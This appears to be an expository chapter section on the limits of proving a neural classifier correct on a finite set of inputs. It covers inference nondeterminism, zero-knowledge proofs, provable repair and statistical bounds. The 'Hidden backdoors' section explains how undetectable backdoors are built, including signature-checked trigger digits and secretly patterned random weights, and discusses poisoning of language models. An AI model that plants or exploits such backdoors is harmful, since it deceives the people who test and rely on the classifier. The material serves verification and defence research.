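The margin rule can cover the last two rows if someone has proved a bound on the rounding error in every setup. Otherwise, the engineer has to repeat the run in each setup.

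### Language models at temperature zero

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, which is the argmax over the vocabulary, so the same prompt should give the same text. In practice the text often varies, because the server combines requests from different users into batches, and the batch size changes with the load.

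Yuan and colleagues ran four language models in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. With bfloat16, the text generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed between configurations for more than 90% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. With 32-bit numbers, it differed for 2.2%. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations.

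Later studies each isolated a single cause. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a program for serving language models. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) sent 3,380 questions to a small model in a different order. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared prompts run alone with the same prompts run in batches of four.

| Source | What changed | Different text | Different answer or grade |
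|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | load | 790 of 1,319 | 33 of 1,319 |
| Xin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B | load | 484 of 1,319 | 16 of 1,319 |
| Rane, Qwen3 4B | order of requests | 29.00% | 1.72% |
| *Vega-Fafnir* | batch of four | 104 of 150 | not given |

Most changes in wording don't change the final answer, and the ones that do barely show up in average accuracy. In Rane's experiment, the two reordered runs changed accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, because nearly as many answers became wrong as became right. These changes don't cancel out in a proof about every prompt on a list.

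Changing the number format has a similar effect. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware in two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and FP16, and got different texts. Recomputing the final scores with 32-bit numbers whenever the margin was small made more of the texts match, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

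### A language model as a classifier

When a language model sorts a fixed list of prompts into classes, the proof depends on how the model gives its answer. The simplest method is to read the class from the first output token, such as "A" or "B". This takes one pass through the network and one argmax, so the margin rule applies directly.

If the model writes out its reasoning first, the class depends on every token before it. According to *Vega-Fafnir*, the leading token's margin was at most 0.25 at 5.6% of positions in answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At that rate, a 125-token answer has about seven positions where a small rounding difference could change the text. Rane also tested settings that are meant to leave the output unchanged. They altered at most 0.41% of grades on multiple-choice questions, which need little text, but 4.53% to 6.53% on MATH500.

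Ties are also common. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so tokens with different exact scores can get the same computed score. For 38% of Rane's questions, the smallest margin in the answer was recorded as exactly zero.

A confident answer is less likely to change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities change when other prompts share the batch. The changes were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for those close to 0 or 1. Rane found that the 10% of questions with the smallest margins accounted for 70% of the changed grades.

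Kasa and colleagues trained 180 classifiers that assign a class without generating text, based on the language models BERT and GPT-2, and changed one serving condition at a time. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed no predicted classes in 226,104 comparisons. With bfloat16, changing the batch size shifted predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points and changed some predicted classes where the margin was small.

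The largest effect came from padding, the filler tokens that programs add to make all the texts in a batch the same length. In the GPT-2 classifiers, the padding came first and shifted every real token to a later position, so the network received a different input. Changing the amount of padding changed the class in about one in five comparisons for these classifiers. The margin rule for rounding errors does not protect against this, because the exact scores change too. Numbering only the real tokens, both in training and in use, solved the problem.

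The other texts in a batch can also affect a text's result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, replacing them with texts of the same length did not change the tested text's scores at all. But some 8-bit programs choose a scale from the largest values in the whole batch, so one user's text affects the rounding of another's. In batches of 256, this changed the class that one type of GPT-2 classifier gave to about 3.7% of texts.

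For a simple classifier, an engineer could run every input in the set at every batch size and padded length that the installed program allows. A server for a large language model has too many combinations for this, because it divides long prompts into pieces, reuses earlier calculations and selects different routines as the load changes.

### What identical outputs cost

The alternative is a batch-invariant program, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch, so one complete run of the list covers every batch. When Rane switched on batch-invariant routines, restarting the model and reordering the requests changed none of the 3,380 texts. Storing part of the model's working memory in 8 bits still changed 3.91% of the grades, because that changes the calculation.

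Early batch-invariant routines were slow. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original routines. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a batch-invariant matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one. A single request that needed reproducible output also cut the throughput of a batch of 11 by 56%, because all the requests had to use the slower routines.

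Newer systems add less overhead. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of each batch fixed without changing the arithmetic. Xin and colleagues found that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, identifies the few values that determine which routine the server uses and fixes them before the server starts.

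| Source | Method | Cost compared with normal serving |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 32-bit numbers throughout | twice the memory and time |
| LMSYS | SGLang's batch-invariant mode | 34.35% slower on average |
| *BlockLock* | batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another serving program | more than twice the latency |
| *BlockLock* | fixed batch shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency |
| Xin and colleagues | built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM | 1.67 to 10.3 times the latency |
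| Xin and colleagues | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency |
| Rane | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, small model | about 4% slower |

The slowdowns vary so much because the models, hardware and loads differ. For a fixed list of prompts, the slowdown hardly matters during the check. It matters mainly afterwards, because the server has to keep running in the same mode for the check to apply. Even Detent's outputs match only for one model on one deployment with the same fixed settings, so a new processor or software version requires running the check again.

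### Proving the outputs of a secret model

Repeating a run requires the weights, which many companies keep secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can convince others that its model gives certain outputs without revealing anything else about the weights. Roughly stated, the company proves that it knows weights that match a given fingerprint and make the network give the stated classes on a list of inputs.

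The company publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, and finding other weights that match it is practically impossible, so the company can't change the model later without changing the fingerprint.

The company rewrites the network as an arithmetic circuit, made up of additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. For a ReLU with input y and output z, the circuit also requires z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z × (z − y) = 0. The last condition means that z is either 0 or y, and the other two select the larger. For example, if y = −3, then z must be 0. To show that a number is not negative, the company writes it in binary with a limited number of bits and shows that each bit b satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0. Argmax is handled the same way. Since the scores are whole numbers, class c beats class j exactly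 when f_c(x) − f_j(x) − 1 ≥ 0.

**Proof.** The company runs the network, records the intermediate values and constructs a proof that they meet all the conditions.

Anyone can check the proof, usually in far less time than it took to produce, by using random challenges. For example, suppose someone claims C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with a thousand rows and columns. Recomputing the product takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random list of numbers r and compare C × r with A × (B × r), which takes three million. If C is wrong, very few choices of r will make the two results match. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate checks that also keep the weights hidden. Someone could still get a false proof accepted by luck or by breaking the cryptography, but the chance is negligible.

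zkCNN (2021), an early system for image classifiers, took 88.3 seconds to prove one prediction by VGG16, a network with 15 million parameters. It can also prove a secret model's accuracy on a public dataset. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) packages such proofs into certificates that a model with fixed, private weights achieves a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. The finite-set property is the case where the accuracy is 100%.

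More recent systems handle language models, mostly by dividing the proof into parts. The system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) splits large matrices into blocks, proves each block separately and merges the proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can work at once. The table gives proving times from four other papers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured the DeepProve system, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, and *DiFR* (2025) quotes times from earlier work. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a system for proving how a company trained a model, which includes proofs of the network's calculations.

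| System | Model | What it proved | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| A general-purpose compiler | Llama-2-7B | one token | 2,646 s | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | one inference | 388 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
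| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | one pass | 803 s, plus 986 s for the commitment | *DiFR* |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 131 s | *zkLLMPoT* |

The proving times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, and the zkLLMPoT figure includes only the operations its proof covers. Checking a proof is much quicker than generating it. The zkLLM proof for Llama-2-7B is 183 kilobytes and takes 2.36 seconds to check.

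Classification suits these systems because a model can output a class in a single pass. Proofs for 1,000 prompts, at 388 seconds each, would take about four and a half days, which a company could accept for an important list. Proving one answer of 2,000 tokens with zkLLM, at 803 seconds per token, would take more than 18 days.

A valid proof shows that the committed model gave the stated outputs on the stated inputs. Like any other proof of the finite-set property, it doesn't show that the labels are right.

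The proof also doesn't show which model customers are using. A company could commit to one model, prove its classes on the list and then serve customers a cheaper one. To rule this out, the company would have to prove each answer against the same commitment, and the customer would have to check that the commitment belongs to the announced model, as *NanoZK* requires. Full proofs are currently too slow for this. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and takes 12.44 milliseconds to check, but it reveals the values along a path of neurons instead of proving the whole calculation.

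Even an honest company may serve a program slightly different from the one in its proof. The circuit uses whole numbers, while the server may run the original weights in bfloat16. If the two programs round differently, an input with a small margin can get one class in the proof and another from the server.

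## What the proof says about inputs outside the set

Even if the installed program is exactly the one in the proof, it will probably receive inputs that are not in S. The finite-set property doesn't restrict the classifier's output on those inputs. To conclude anything about that output, an engineer needs a further assumption, for example that the new inputs come from the same source as the tested ones, or that the classifier's scores change slowly as the input changes.

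### Fitting any list of labels

A network can match any labels assigned to a finite set of inputs and output anything on other inputs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves this with a network that has one layer of ReLU neurons.

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the required classes are A, B and A. A positive output means class A and a negative output means class B, so outputs of 1, −1 and 1 will do. The construction puts one neuron's threshold just below each input:

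c(x) = w₁ × ReLU(x − 0.5) + w₂ × ReLU(x − 1.5) + w₃ × ReLU(x − 2.5)

At x = 1 only the first neuron is active, at x = 2 the first two are, and at x = 3 all three are. The weights therefore follow one at a time:

- 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2
- 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8
- 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 16

At x = 4 this network outputs 11, which means class A. Adding a fourth neuron with threshold 3.5 and weight −24 changes that output to −1, which means class B, and leaves the output unchanged at every x up to 3.5. Choosing a different weight can produce any other output at 4. The three checks therefore give no information about the class at 4.

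For inputs with d coordinates, the network first multiplies each coordinate by its own constant and adds the results, which places every input on a line. If the inputs are all different, some choice of constants keeps them apart on the line. With n inputs, the network needs n weights, n thresholds and these d constants, or 2n + d numbers. For the 10,000 MNIST test images of 784 pixels, that is 20,784. To handle ten classes, a final layer gives class k the score 2k × c(x) − k², where c(x) is the required digit. This score is largest for the digit nearest to c(x).

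Ordinary training can also produce such networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.6-million-weight image classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, once with the true labels and once with random ones, and did not have to adjust the training settings for the random labels. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on their training labels. On new images, the first was right 85.75% of the time and the second 9.78%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels.

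Even a classifier that gives the true label for every input in S can be wrong on inputs outside S. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can be made to fit the training data exactly while giving random labels on the test data. A network trained only on true labels usually does well on new images, but the evidence for this comes from testing it on new images.

The constructions also work in rounded arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) shows that, for suitable activation functions, a floating-point network can reproduce a chosen function exactly on the floating-point inputs between −1 and 1.

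### Repairing a network on listed inputs

If some members of S fail, an engineer may want to correct the network instead of rejecting it. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, change the weights of one layer so that every listed input meets its requirement. Their example is a small network that, for inputs from 0 to 2, computes

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The original network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repaired network should output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5.

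Changing a weight in a ReLU network has two effects. Doubling the weight in the second neuron, for instance, gives ReLU(2x − 1), which is steeper but also switches on at 0.5 instead of 1. Because of this switching, repairing even a single layer is NP-hard. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the difficulty as follows:

1. Make two copies of the network. One copy keeps its weights and decides which neurons are on. The other copy uses those decisions and calculates the output.
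2. Choose a layer of the second copy. For a fixed input, the on-off decisions no longer change, so the output is a linear function of the changes to that layer's weights.
3. Write every requirement as linear inequalities in those changes. For the argmax rule, these say that the required class leads each rival by at least some small positive amount.
4. Give the inequalities to a linear programming solver, which finds the smallest change that satisfies them all or proves that there is none.

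In the example, let p and q be the changes to the weights on x in the two neurons. The new outputs are −0.5 − 0.5p at x = 0.5 and −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q at x = 1.5. The first requirement puts p between 0.6 and 1. The smallest total change is p = 0.6 and q ≈ 1.133, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. (The solver may also change the second neuron's bias, but the best solution leaves it alone.)

The repair also changes the output at inputs that nobody listed:

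| x | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (listed) | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| just below 1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| just above 1 | −1 | −0.47 |
| 1.5 (listed) | −1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.07 |

The output now jumps at x = 1, because the second neuron still switches on there but immediately contributes about 1.13. The solver minimises the change to the weights, but this does not limit the change to the outputs.

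Sotoudeh and Thakur measured this side effect on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, cut down to nine classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of about 500 ordinary photographs but only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult ones. They repaired it on subsets of the difficult photographs and compared the result with fine-tuning, which is further training on the same photographs until the network classifies them all correctly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on the ordinary photographs with each method.

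| Photographs repaired | Loss after repair | Loss after fine-tuning, two settings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 10.2 and 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 13.8 and 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 15.4 and 13.4 |

The repair figures are for the layer where repair lost the least accuracy. They are slightly optimistic because the same ordinary photographs were used to choose that layer and to measure its loss. With all 752 photographs, the method found a repair in seven of the ten layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the last.

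Repair can also improve accuracy on unlisted inputs. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an MNIST network on 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to a foggy version of it. Each line contains infinitely many images, but the network's output is linear between the points where a neuron switches on or off, so repairing the 16,024 endpoints of these linear pieces was enough. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on the foggy test images from 19.5% to 65.5% and lowered it on the clear ones by 5.9 points.

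Later methods remove some restrictions. The 2021 method returns a two-copy network, which ordinary software is not designed to handle. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) keeps the network's original structure. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees the class of every listed image for the transformers now common in image recognition. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) edits networks to satisfy a property over a whole region of inputs, and reports tests on image classifiers and on BERT models that classify text sentiment. Its 2025 successor, *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, constrains how the output responds to changes in the input, and reports tests on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. *Provable Fairness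 Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) replaces each listed input with the set of all inputs similar to it, uses intervals to bound the values reaching the last layer, and solves for the smallest change to that layer.

A repaired network is a new network, so proofs about the old one no longer apply. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) makes the same point about safety cases, which must still hold after a patch. It also notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them. Rounding can change the network's outputs, but for a finite S, rerunning the rounded network on the whole list takes little compute. An engineer can protect inputs that already pass by including them in the repair list, but this protects only the inputs on the list.

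### Hidden backdoors

The loss from a repair is accidental, but someone can also deliberately make a network fail outside S. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it change the class by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on its own data and finds it accurate. The company then secretly sells applicants advice on which last digits of the requested amount will guarantee approval.

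One construction adds a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The construction has three steps:

1. Treat some of the input's least significant digits as a slot for a signature, and the rest of the input as the message.
2. Add neurons that check, with the public key, whether the slot holds a valid signature of the message.
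3. If it does, output the class the attacker wants. Otherwise, output the original classifier's class.

Finding an input on which the new classifier differs from the old one would require forging a signature. If one in 2¹²⁸ slot values is valid, a billion random tests have about a 3 × 10⁻³⁰ chance of including a valid one.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who reads the weights. It applies to networks whose first layer has random weights followed by cosines, and where only the last layer is trained. The company trains the network on the bank's data exactly as the bank asked, but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding a secret list of small numbers to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the class.

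| | Signature backdoor | Random-weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | any | one-layer cosine networks |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to invert) | certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points, are hard |
| Hidden from someone who sees | outputs only | all weights and the training data |
| Can an observer copy the trick? | no, each input needs its own signature | yes, after seeing one input before and after |

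Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random ReLU networks under a different assumption. They leave open whether a backdoor hidden from someone who reads the weights can survive the training that most networks go through. They show that the signature backdoor can survive further gradient-based training, because any network can be rebuilt so that this training does not change it.

If the attacker knows the list of inputs in advance, the proof offers no protection, because the attacker only has to make sure that no input on the list triggers the backdoor. Keeping the list secret hardly helps against the signature backdoor, because no efficient procedure for choosing inputs is likely to find a trigger. In both cases, the proof is still correct for the inputs on the list.

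The theorems concern checkers with limited computing time. Running the classifier on every possible input would find the triggers, but the constructions need inputs long enough to make this infeasible. On the 860,672-point collision-avoidance grid, it is feasible and would find any backdoor. A sound verifier could never certify the backdoored cosine network as robust, because every input has a nearby trigger. But if that verifier were also efficient, it could hardly ever certify an honest network from the same training method, because otherwise its verdicts would reveal which networks have backdoors.

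Some backdoors are easier to recover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the examples' labels. If training on those examples installs the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The result does not cover the constructions above, which act through the weights or the random numbers. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and a list of ordinary inputs contains none.

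A defender may be able to bypass a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this by using a known structure in the true answers. For example, if the true function g satisfies g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r) for every r, the defender can pick r at random and run the model on x + r and r instead of x. With suitable arithmetic, each of these inputs is random by itself, so an attacker who chose x has no control over what the model receives. Few practical classification tasks have this kind of structure.

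### Random samples

If the tested inputs are a random sample of those the classifier will meet, passing every test limits how often it can fail. Let p be the failure rate, meaning the probability that a random input gets the wrong class. The probability that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

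p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For n = 10,000, the 95% confidence bound of 3/n is 0.03%. A classifier with a higher failure rate would pass all 10,000 tests less than 5% of the time. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n, or 0.046%.

The bound never reaches zero. A classifier that makes a million decisions a day could have a failure rate of 0.03%, which is 300 mistakes a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure, each with a known correct answer.

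The calculation requires the tests to be independent and to come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one car journey are not independent, and a sample taken in summer may not represent winter. An attacker who uses a secret key to pick inputs is not sampling from that source, so a tiny failure rate does not protect against a backdoor.

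The classifier must also be fixed before anyone draws the sample, because the formula can fail when training has fitted the weights to the sample. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with random labels. The network matches those labels on all 50,000 training images, so the formula would give a failure rate of at most 0.006%, but the network would be wrong on about 90% of new images with labels drawn the same way.

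### Generalisation bounds and verified regions

Generalisation bounds are theorems that limit the difference between the error rate on a sample and the true error rate. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, start from a standard one. Suppose that training could have chosen any of M settings of the weights. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

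true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(M/δ) / (2n))

This holds even if training used the sample, but M is usually enormous. The CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues has 1,649,402 weights, which at 32 bits each have about 2^(52.8 million) possible settings. With 50,000 images, the formula bounds the error rate by 19, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

If the sample played no part in training, M is 1. For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the formula adds only 1.22 percentage points to the observed error. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, 2017) likewise gets numerically tight bounds for deep networks by using separate validation data. The formula works for any observed error, but if none of the 10,000 tests fails, the bound 3/n is about 40 times tighter.

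Walker and Lomuscio try to improve the bound with results from a verifier. Suppose a verifier has proved that the classifier is right throughout a region that contains a known share v of all inputs. Mistakes can then occur only outside the region. Their formula reduces the added term from 1.22 points to 1.00 if v is 50% and to 0.89 if v is 90%. The term is still about 0.87 at v = 100%, when no mistakes are possible.

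However, the formula can't be correct at every confidence level. Suppose v is 50% and the classifier is wrong on every input outside the region, so the true error is 50%. With 10,000 tests and 99.99% confidence, the formula adds 1.75 points to the observed error, and it should fail at most 0.01% of the time. It fails whenever the observed error is below 48.25%, which happens about 0.022% of the time. The proof ignores the uncertainty from tests inside the region, but the number of tests that land there varies from sample to sample, and the observed error varies with it.

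A verified region can still reduce how many inputs need labels and tests, even if the engineer doesn't know v. Suppose an engineer draws 100,000 random inputs, and 90,000 fall in a region fixed beforehand where a proof guarantees the right class. Only the other 10,000 need labels and tests. If all of them pass, the classifier is right on all 100,000, and its failure rate is at most 3/100,000, or 0.003%, at 95% confidence. But the verified class must be the true class throughout the region. That is an assumption if the region is, say, every slight alteration of a labelled photograph.

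### Covering a region with checked points

A covering argument can prove that the classifier never fails in a region, whereas a sample only bounds how often it fails. The argument requires that every input in the region is within distance d of a checked point, and that each difference between two scores changes by at most L per unit of distance. As with Lipschitz networks, if a checked point has a margin above L × d, the classifier outputs the same class for every input within d of it. If every checked point has such a margin for the same class, the classifier outputs that class throughout the region.

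Suppose the classifier takes two numbers, each between 0 and 1, and L is 4. The finite set contains the centres of the 100 cells in a 10 × 10 grid over this square. If distance is the larger of the changes in the two coordinates, every point in the square is within 0.05 of a centre, so L × d is 0.2. If the smallest margin at the centres is 0.25, the classifier outputs the same class at every point in the square, with a margin of at least 0.05.

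The number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The table keeps ten cells per input and assumes a microsecond per check.

| Inputs | Points to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001 s |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 s |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | a number of years with 771 digits |

Halving the margin requires halving d, which multiplies the number of points by 4 for two input variables and by 1,024 for ten.

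The value of L needs a proof as well. An estimate based on the steepest change between tested points could miss a steeper change elsewhere. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a sound bound, but often one that is far too high. If each of six layers can triple a difference, the product is 729. With a margin of 0.25, the square would need about 2.1 million points instead of 100. Some classifiers have no finite L, including the line classifier for 2 × 2 images and the repaired network whose output jumps at x = 1.

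Covering also fails where the class changes. If the scores vary continuously, any path from one class to another passes through a tie, and near the tie the margin is too small for covering to work. The proof can cover the interior of each class but leaves a strip around the boundary uncovered. Rounding the inputs to a grid, as Jia and Rinard do, removes the need for L and leaves no such strip, because the network then receives only checked points.

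### Tiling a space of scenes

An image has too many pixels to cover directly, but the scenes that produce it may vary in only a few ways. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, use this in a method called Tiler. Their test case is a camera above a straight road. The camera can shift up to 40 units to either side, where a unit is about 5 centimetres, and turn up to 60° either way. A network receives a 32 × 32 image and estimates the shift and the angle. Although the image has 1,024 pixels, two numbers determine it completely. Tiler works as follows:

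1. Divide all combinations of shift and angle into small tiles. With sides of 0.1 units and 0.1°, there are 800 × 1,200 = 960,000.
2. Read off the range of correct answers for each tile, such as a shift between 10.0 and 10.1.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take within the tile. These ranges form a box that contains every image the camera could take there.
4. Use a solver to find the range of the network's outputs over the box.
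5. Compare the two ranges. If the outputs lie between 9.7 and 10.6, the error is at most 0.6, the larger of 10.6 − 10.0 and 10.1 − 9.7.

The tiles cover every modelled scene, so the largest error bound over all tiles holds for every image in the model. The solver took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

| | Shift (units) | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Proved limit on the error | 12.66 | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08° |

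The gap between the rows is fairly small, so the large bounds mostly reflect real errors. Large bounds are also rare, since the proved limit for the shift is below 2.65 units for 99% of the scenes.

Yang and Rinard's network outputs numbers, but their result also proves something about classes. Suppose a rule outputs "left" if the estimated shift is negative and "right" if it is positive. The estimate is never off by more than 12.66, so the class is correct whenever the camera is farther than that from the centre, which is the case in 68% of the scenes. Using the separate bound for each tile raises this to at least 92%. As in the covering argument, a strip near the centre remains unproved. Yang and Rinard also describe a version of Tiler that handles classes directly.

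Smaller tiles give tighter bounds, but halving both sides of each tile quadruples the number of tiles. Larger tiles don't always save time, because the solver has to handle more neurons that could be either on or off. The total time went up again when the tiles' sides were longer than 0.2. A third variable, such as the camera's height, would multiply the number of tiles by the number of steps in its range, so Yang and Rinard expect the method to work mainly for scenes with few variables.

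The model of the scene takes the place of the list S. It consists of a road with three painted lines under a black sky, with no shadows, rain or other cars. The proof covers every image the model can produce, so it does not cover a real photograph with a car in it. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether a given image could come from the model, but they can check whether the image lies in one of the boxes. If it does, the network's output is close to its output for some modelled scene, and the proof limits the error for that scene.
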